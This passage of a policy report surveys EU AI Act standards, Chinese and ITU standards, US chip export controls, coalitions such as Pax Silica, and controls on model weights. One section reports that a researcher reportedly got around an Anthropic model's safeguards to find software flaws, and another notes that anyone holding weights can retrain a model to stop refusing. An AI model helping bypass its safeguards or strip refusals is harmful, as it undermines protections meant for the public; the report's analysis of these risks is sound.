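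The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the EU's high-risk duties and gave unfinished standards as one reason. It also cited the late appointment of national authorities, and said that keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 could significantly increase companies' costs. Companies would have had to comply without the standards that were supposed to explain how. The delay is 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and 12 months for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still unfinished.

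The postponement gives companies more time to sell high-risk systems that may never have to comply. A system that reaches the market before the new dates has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, according to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company can keep selling new units of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an older recruitment program indefinitely.

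Critics disagree about what the EU should have done instead. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". On that view, finishing the standards would make the Act easier to follow, but it would still demand too much. The extra time did solve a problem for companies, though, because they could not follow standards that did not exist.

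Other critics object to how privately the standards are written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that JTC 21 published no minutes or list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was one of the WTO's principles for standards and part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in November.

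Reading the finished standards can also cost money. The German edition of EN 18286 starts at 149.80 euros, according to Germany's standards body (DIN, 2026). That is a small price for a company, but it could deter a job applicant who wants to know what an employer's software has to do. In a case brought by two non-profit organisations, the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024).

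The ten sets of standards would have done little for frontier safety even if all of them had arrived on time. The Act would also give a presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow harmonised standards, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. The Commission instead directs developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption.

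### China's standards and the ITU's benchmarks

China writes its own national standards, some of which are mandatory. GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content. GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It covers checking training data for illegal material and testing whether a model refuses forbidden requests.

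The second standard is recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, but licensing can make it close to compulsory. Many public chatbots in China need a government security assessment before launch, and a provider that ignored the standard would probably struggle to pass. The standard mainly covers risks involving content and users' rights, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The committee behind it also published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 that discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but this is only guidance. China's generative AI rules apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

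The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives governments another place to work on standards. Its recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. One of its expert groups, Study Group 21, is working on benchmarks for AI, and the ITU held a workshop on the subject at a summit in Geneva in July 2026. At the same summit, a Chinese government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity, Tanner and colleagues report. The invitation could help countries that cannot afford to build their own tests, and it could also spread Chinese methods, as training through WAICO might. Shared benchmarks would make models easier to compare, but governments would still have to decide which results are unacceptable.

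### Accepting another country's tests

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each government accepts tests or certificates from approved bodies in the other's territory, so companies can avoid repeating tests in each market. Under the AI Act, a body outside the EU can assess high-risk systems if its country has a suitable agreement with the EU. There is no equivalent yet for frontier models.

Governments would first need results they could compare. The World Internet Conference's top proposal for joint action is coordinated safety evaluations whose evidence others can interpret and review. The Network's 2024 pilot showed that a government could badly misjudge the risk if it accepted a foreign result without knowing how the testers had prompted the model.

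Mutual recognition also requires countries to trust each other's testers. Britain might accept an American evaluation of a model's hacking ability, but the United States would be much less likely to accept a Chinese one, even if China and the United States had both voted for the standard it followed. Mutual recognition therefore seems most likely to begin between allies and with ordinary commercial systems.

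### Can standards keep up with the models?

The main objection to relying on standards is that they take too long to write. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would increase roughly a thousandfold during a typical three-year ISO project. Experts could start by writing tests for a chatbot and finish when companies are using teams of autonomous agents. In Europe, 38 months passed between the Commission's request for standards and the completion of the first one.

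This argument is weaker against standards that do not depend on what a model can do. A common vocabulary, a log format or a list of facts to include in an incident report can stay useful through several generations of models. The argument is much stronger against tests of dangerous capabilities, because an official test that is too easy or too familiar to the model could give false reassurance.

Defenders of the system reply that governments can use documents that are quicker to produce in the meantime. ISO and IEC can publish technical specifications, which need less agreement than full standards. A code of practice can be ready in months. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, and these carry the same presumption of conformity.

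Each of these options has a drawback. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect", as the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the Omnibus, so a company that follows one has less protection if a regulator challenges it. The European emergency measures save time by having fewer people write the drafts and by skipping a vote, though campaigners already thought the process was too closed. Common specifications bypass the standards bodies, but the Commission would need enough experts of its own to write them well.

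For frontier models, documents that are quicker to produce than a full standard are probably the better choice for now. Testers are still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a full standard could commit regulators to methods that soon fail. Frontier developers have no harmonised standard to follow partly because standards take a long time to write, but also because the Commission has not asked for one. Even a fast standards body would need a government to decide how much risk to allow before it could set a pass mark.

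## Export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment

Several governments have set exact limits on the chips that companies may sell abroad, though governments have not agreed on how capable a model may be. These limits are national laws, and breaking them can lead to fines or prison. They affect who can train a frontier model, but not what a developer that already has the chips may build.

### Why Wassenaar has no AI chip control

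The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main multilateral export control regime for dual-use items and conventional arms. It began work in 1996 as the successor to Cocom, through which Western allies had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Taiwan and Israel are not members.

Wassenaar's members keep two common lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods and technologies. They undertake to control the listed items through their own laws, but the arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Members exchange information about some sales and refusals, but nobody inspects their licensing offices. They also agreed that the arrangement would not be directed against any state, which makes it poorly suited to a policy aimed at China.

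All 42 members must agree to add an item to the lists, so Russia can block a control on AI chips. It has a strong reason to do so because Western governments have restricted chip sales to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China is not a member, so it cannot veto additions and has not committed to applying the lists.

The existing dual-use list covers powerful computers, but it measures them by their speed on calculations with 64-bit numbers, the kind scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the measure misses much of what an AI chip can do.

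Like-minded governments have responded by agreeing on controls informally and then writing them into their own laws. In September 2024, for example, the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, and waived its licence requirement for countries with equivalent rules. In 2025 the EU added items to its control list that Wassenaar had not formally adopted. This is quicker than waiting for Russia to agree, but governments have no common text they must follow, and a partner can drop out by changing its own regulations.

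### Four governments, one supply chain

Parallel controls can work for AI chips because a few places dominate their production. American companies design most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips.

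| Government | Main controls affecting China |
|---|---|
| United States | Licences for advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022, and for high-bandwidth memory since December 2024 |
| Netherlands | No licences for EUV machines since 2019; licences for some less advanced lithography machines since September 2023, extended to older models in 2024 |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023 |
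| Taiwan | Permits for exports to listed companies, which have included the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |

The Dutch and Japanese rules followed talks with the United States in January 2023. Neither set of rules names China as its target, and the three governments never published what they had agreed. In December 2024 the United States exempted both countries from some of its rules on foreign-made equipment because they had their own controls.

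The United States can also apply its export controls to companies in countries that do not cooperate. Under its foreign direct product rule, US export law can cover a product made abroad if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* sets out the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, which applies only if the product is of a listed kind and is going to a covered destination.

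Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule covers chips that never enter the United States. A Malaysian reseller that wants to send a server containing TSMC chips to Shanghai needs an American licence. US officials cannot search its warehouse without Malaysia's help, but they can put the reseller on the Entity List, which would require anyone supplying it with American goods to get a licence.

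### How a chip is classified

The main American measure of an AI chip is its total processing performance (TPP). It is roughly the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak operations per second (trillions) × bit length

Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the result is often the same at 8 bits as at 16. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

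Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market. The chip can perform 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200, an unrestricted design from the same Hopper family, reaches about 989 trillion, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800. A weaker chip can also need one if its performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a company could sell several small chips that together did the work of a restricted one. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more are covered if their density is at least 1.6, and those between 1,600 and 2,400 are covered if it is at least 3.2.

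The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 2.9. This puts it 32 points below one threshold and slightly below the other, which is clearly deliberate. The H200 is at more than three times the main limit. US rules changed again in November 2026, but none of the four main changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, alters these thresholds.

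| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Below the thresholds, but a separate order has required a licence since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Normally refused |

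TPP does not measure how quickly a chip moves data in and out of its memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. The H20 is slow at calculation but has fast memory, so it is much more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. This was one reason the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the chip after all.

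### From refusal to approval, 2025–2026

That order effectively banned sales for only a few months. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue from Chinese sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

President Trump went much further in December 2025 by approving H200 sales to China. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25 percent of those sales, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chip dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line, but it has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

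BIS wrote the new policy into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits.

The rule in the Federal Register also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. If American customers received 400,000 H200s, for example, customers in China and Macau could receive up to 200,000. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. The buyer must screen its own customers to stop unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the products before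 export. These conditions protect American supply and limit military use, but they do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities or report on what it trains.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to sell more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to records released by a committee of the House of Representatives. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips through the parent company and a subsidiary, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000. The US defence department has designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

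The records mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", and very little shipped for months. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then, the delay was mostly on the Chinese side. In August, China's government approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the US had allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland.

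Sales then rose briefly. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. By then H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approvals.

Some of the American approvals may not have had a proper review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites unnamed sources who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 licences and sometimes told them to overrule other departments' objections. If this is accurate, the number of approvals is weak evidence that the buyers met the conditions.

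### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent controlled chips in other countries even when they could not buy them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). ByteDance, for example, could train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips that required a licence to ship to Beijing.

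The United States restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment on it until January. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre provides that computing power to those companies' subsidiaries, wherever the subsidiaries are.

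"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. At a typical efficiency of 40 percent, that many chips would take roughly a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and ten years to perform 10^26. The limit therefore allows ordinary business computing and small models, but not frontier training on a competitive schedule. A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one.

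Data centres that already exceeded the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social media app. ByteDance runs some of the largest of these systems and also develops frontier models, so a data centre's owner would have to know which one ByteDance was running. This may be hard to check because both can use the same chips.

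The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Chip factories will also find it harder to accept a designer's assurance that an advanced chip is not meant for AI. This addresses an older problem, seen in 2024 when TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design firm after a chip it had made for the firm appeared to match one in a Huawei AI processor.

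The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. BIS had never enforced it.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the November rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule was the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026). Within one year, the US government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies and then restricted the same companies' ability to rent chips in Malaysia.

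### China's controls and the trade truce

China has its own export controls, which are strongest on raw materials. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chip-making equipment. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics, since August 2023, and for seven rare earths since April 2025. It also restricts exports of technologies such as rare-earth processing and algorithms that personalise recommendations.

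On 9 October 2025, China announced a much broader set of rules that resembled the American ones. A company anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the buyer wanted the materials for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. A Dutch manufacturer could have needed China's permission to send a machine to Taiwan, much as a Malaysian reseller needs US permission to send a server to China.

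Ten days earlier, the United States had published its own expansion, the Affiliates Rule. It would have extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and similar lists to any firm at least 50 percent owned by them. This would have made it harder for listed companies to evade the restrictions through new subsidiaries.

In November 2025, the two governments suspended both sets of rules for a year as part of a trade truce. The American suspension still applies, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved its end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce.

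On the same day, China announced a two-month extension of its suspension of an April 2025 ban on exporting dual-use items to 16 American entities. Suppliers must still apply for a licence for each sale, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The suspension of the October rare-earth rules was also due to end in November 2026. China probably extended it too, since both governments were acting on the same round of talks, but this announcement does not cover it.

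The truce did not suspend the main American chip controls or China's April 2025 licence requirements for rare earths. The two countries' talks on AI also do not cover chips. Both governments have therefore kept their strongest means of pressure, and either could bring back its suspended rules in January 2027.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Smugglers usually buy servers containing AI chips through a company in a third country, give false information about the final customer and then ship the servers to China. Nobody knows how many chips arrive this way. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had little direct evidence.

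Prosecutors have found much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, less than 5 percent of the median estimate for a single year. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which prosecutors said the men had obtained by lying about the final users.

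Nvidia long maintained that there was no evidence of significant diversion. In November 2026, as Congress moved to tighten chip controls, the company's board set up a national security committee, according to Stanciuc. California's attorney general is investigating whether advanced Nvidia chips reached China and whether the company misled investors, EconoTimes reports.

Customs officers struggle to stop illegal shipments because the goods are small, valuable and legal almost everywhere. A server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits in a crate, and an official who opens it in Kuala Lumpur has no reason to seize it unless the paperwork is visibly false. To address this, the November rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions and new licence requirements. But the rule adds work for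 a licensing office that already struggled to track chips after their sale, and companies have a conflict of interest when they investigate transactions they profit from.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls point to the difference in computing power. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the UN's scientific panel showing that the United States has about 75 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese factories cannot easily increase that output without EUV machines. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

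The United States had more capital and larger cloud companies before the controls began, so the supercomputer figures do not directly measure the controls' effect. The figures also count machines by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia do not appear in China's share.

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. By August 2026, Chinese chips had largely taken over the domestic market that Nvidia once led, according to James. The critics' strongest evidence is that Beijing did not let Chinese companies take all the H200 chips the United States approved, which a government desperate for computing power presumably would have done. This also weakens Nvidia's long-standing argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, since China's government turned down the sales to avoid that dependence.

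Chinese companies seem to want American chips more than their government does. Developers applied for millions of them, and smuggling is further evidence of demand. Officials are willing to accept slower progress in AI now in exchange for a domestic supplier that the United States cannot cut off. The controls have probably made training more expensive for Chinese developers and delayed some of it, but they have not stopped those developers from producing strong models, many of them open-weight.

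The value of export controls for safety is more doubtful. One argument for them is that a lead over China gives American developers time to test their models carefully. This improves safety only if they use the time that way, which no export control requires. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford and train any model it likes. The controls can also make cooperation harder, because Chinese officials have less reason to discuss the risks of frontier models with a government that is trying to prevent China from building them.

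### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has tried to turn its separate arrangements with suppliers into a coalition called Pax Silica, which the State Department launched on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, leads it. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the coalition's aim as building a group of trusted partners that can compete with China across the AI supply chain.

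Pax Silica's founding declaration is a political commitment that does not require signatories to control any product, match American licensing rules or share information about buyers. In the text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "affirm" a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and "recall" President Trump's call for economic alliances.

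Ten partners joined Pax Silica around the second summit in June 2026. They were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Kazakhstan, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU itself. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, including the EU, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The counts differ partly because Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement and did not sign the declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's commitment as "working with global partners" on AI and supply-chain security, wording that does not commit the EU to any particular action.

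The Dutch signature is probably the most useful of the ten, because of ASML. But the Netherlands had controlled ASML's exports for years before it joined, and the declaration adds nothing to those controls. Bean records complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

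The initiative has one practical project, a system that verifies the origin of chips and minerals and speeds up their passage through customs. The State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for it. The system will start in Panama's ports and could expand to other members. A reliable record of where a server came from and where it went could also help detect smuggling, although officials have presented the system mainly as a way to speed up trade.

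A smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists nine partners that signed with the United States: the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The group does not include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, or Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips.

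This declaration is more specific about what the members want to protect. It defines sensitive technologies as software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. Its definition of critical infrastructure covers energy, transport, communications, logistics and digital platforms. The members will set up five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026):

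- policies to encourage innovation
- adoption of AI in strategic sectors
- security of production chains
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- resilience of technological infrastructure

The text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Each government would still have to decide on any new restriction under its own law. Members could use the working group on production chains to coordinate chip controls without Russia's veto, but they have not promised to do so.

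*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten countries of "building an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The group is certainly exclusive, but the declaration doesn't block anything. The accusation of a blockade fits American export law much better.

Signing the declaration did not protect a country from that law either. BIS announced its new rule on the day of the ceremony. Singapore, one of the ten signatories, was among the five countries BIS named as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips going to Singapore now need an American licence unless the customer is an American company. The declaration contains no exemption for Singapore and no procedure for getting off the list.

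## Controls on model weights and on foreign access to models

Controls on who can use a finished frontier model are harder to write than chip controls, which affect who can train one, because a model can reach foreign users in several ways. Its developer can send the weights abroad, let foreigners use the model over the internet without sharing the weights, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The United States issued a licence requirement for weights in January 2025 and restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but neither measure is still in force.

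### Why a model is harder to control than a chip

Unlike chips, model weights can be stolen without being removed, because they are a file that can be copied. The developer may not notice the theft, and every copy works as well as the original. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that introduced the American control on weights, warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

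Someone in Nairobi can use a model hosted on a server in Virginia without the weights leaving that server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The difference matters for safety because a developer that hosts its own model can monitor users, block dangerous requests and close accounts, while someone who holds the weights can run the model unobserved and train it to stop refusing requests.

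According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US Commerce Department had long held that a company was not exporting when it let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer has not published) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The requirement applied to every country. The main purpose was to keep the most capable models away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections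 before the weights spread.

An American developer that had trained such a model could have stored the weights in an Indian data centre without a licence if the site met the rule's security conditions, because an exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Giving the weights to an Indian company would have required a licence, which officials would normally have refused, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The Indian company could still have used the model over the internet, since the rule placed no new restriction on that. The text of the rule is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

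The rule also applied to foreign developers that trained their models on controlled American chips. A French company that did so in France would have needed American permission to send its weights to a company in India, even if it had fine-tuned the model first. BIS also told American cloud companies to watch for foreign companies whose American subsidiaries might pay for a training run in the United States and then send the weights to the parent company's country, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

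Open-weight models were exempt because US export law does not cover published technology. A closed model built on an open-weight one was also exempt, unless its developer trained it further using more operations than a set limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, for example, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25.

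The exemption for openly published weights is easy to defend in practice, because a file can't be contained once thousands of people have downloaded it. But it meant that a developer that kept its weights secure needed a licence to share them with one foreign company, though it could have published them for anyone to download without one.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although news reports had often described the announcement as a repeal. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS deleted the control-list entry for weights on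 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. The control had formally existed for 22 months.

### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments, companies and individuals. The order made no exception for allies and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for all users.

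According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Officials worried that attackers could use the method to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed this, saying that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

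Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a military intelligence regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence if an item might reach the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

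Commerce often sends private letters of this kind about chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but the letter to Anthropic used a rule about a few hostile countries to restrict every foreigner.

The directive also treated remote use of a model as an export, which contradicted the department's published opinions. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires, and whether unrestricted open-weight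 models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Commerce lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the loss of the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 30 June, when Commerce removed the remaining restrictions. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or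 circumstances changed.

For two weeks, the June letter restricted how a company used its own models internally, which almost no other AI rule does. A foreign engineer at Anthropic's headquarters needed a licence to use Mythos 5, but an American colleague doing the same work did not, because the restriction depended on the user's nationality and not on the risk of the work.

Commerce has not turned the letter's reasoning into a general rule. As the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, the November rule covers remote access to chips and servers, not access to models. Other developers therefore cannot tell whether letting foreigners use a model counts as an export, or which capability would lead Commerce to send them a similar letter.

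### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit requirement.

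The order does not mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to decide whether a model is covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST, whose institute already tests unreleased models under separate agreements, has only a consultative role. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This could be the most useful part of the order, because early access helps defenders only if someone tells them what to fix.

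A developer can decline to take part without breaking the law. But the letter to Anthropic showed that the government could block a model under export law even though the order disclaimed licensing. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step that the government had requested. It may have agreed for its own reasons, but the request was probably hard to refuse because its main rival had just lost two models overnight.

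| How a foreigner gets the model | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives closed weights | Licence above 10^26 operations, with exceptions for partners | Licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No entry for weights on the US control list |
| Uses the model remotely | No new restriction | Licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No general restriction; Commerce can reimpose the one on Anthropic |
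| Downloads open weights | Exempt | Not covered | No restriction |

### The multilateral control lists

Both American measures were unilateral. The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list had no entry for model weights when BIS wrote its own entry in January 2025, and adding one would require Russia's consent.

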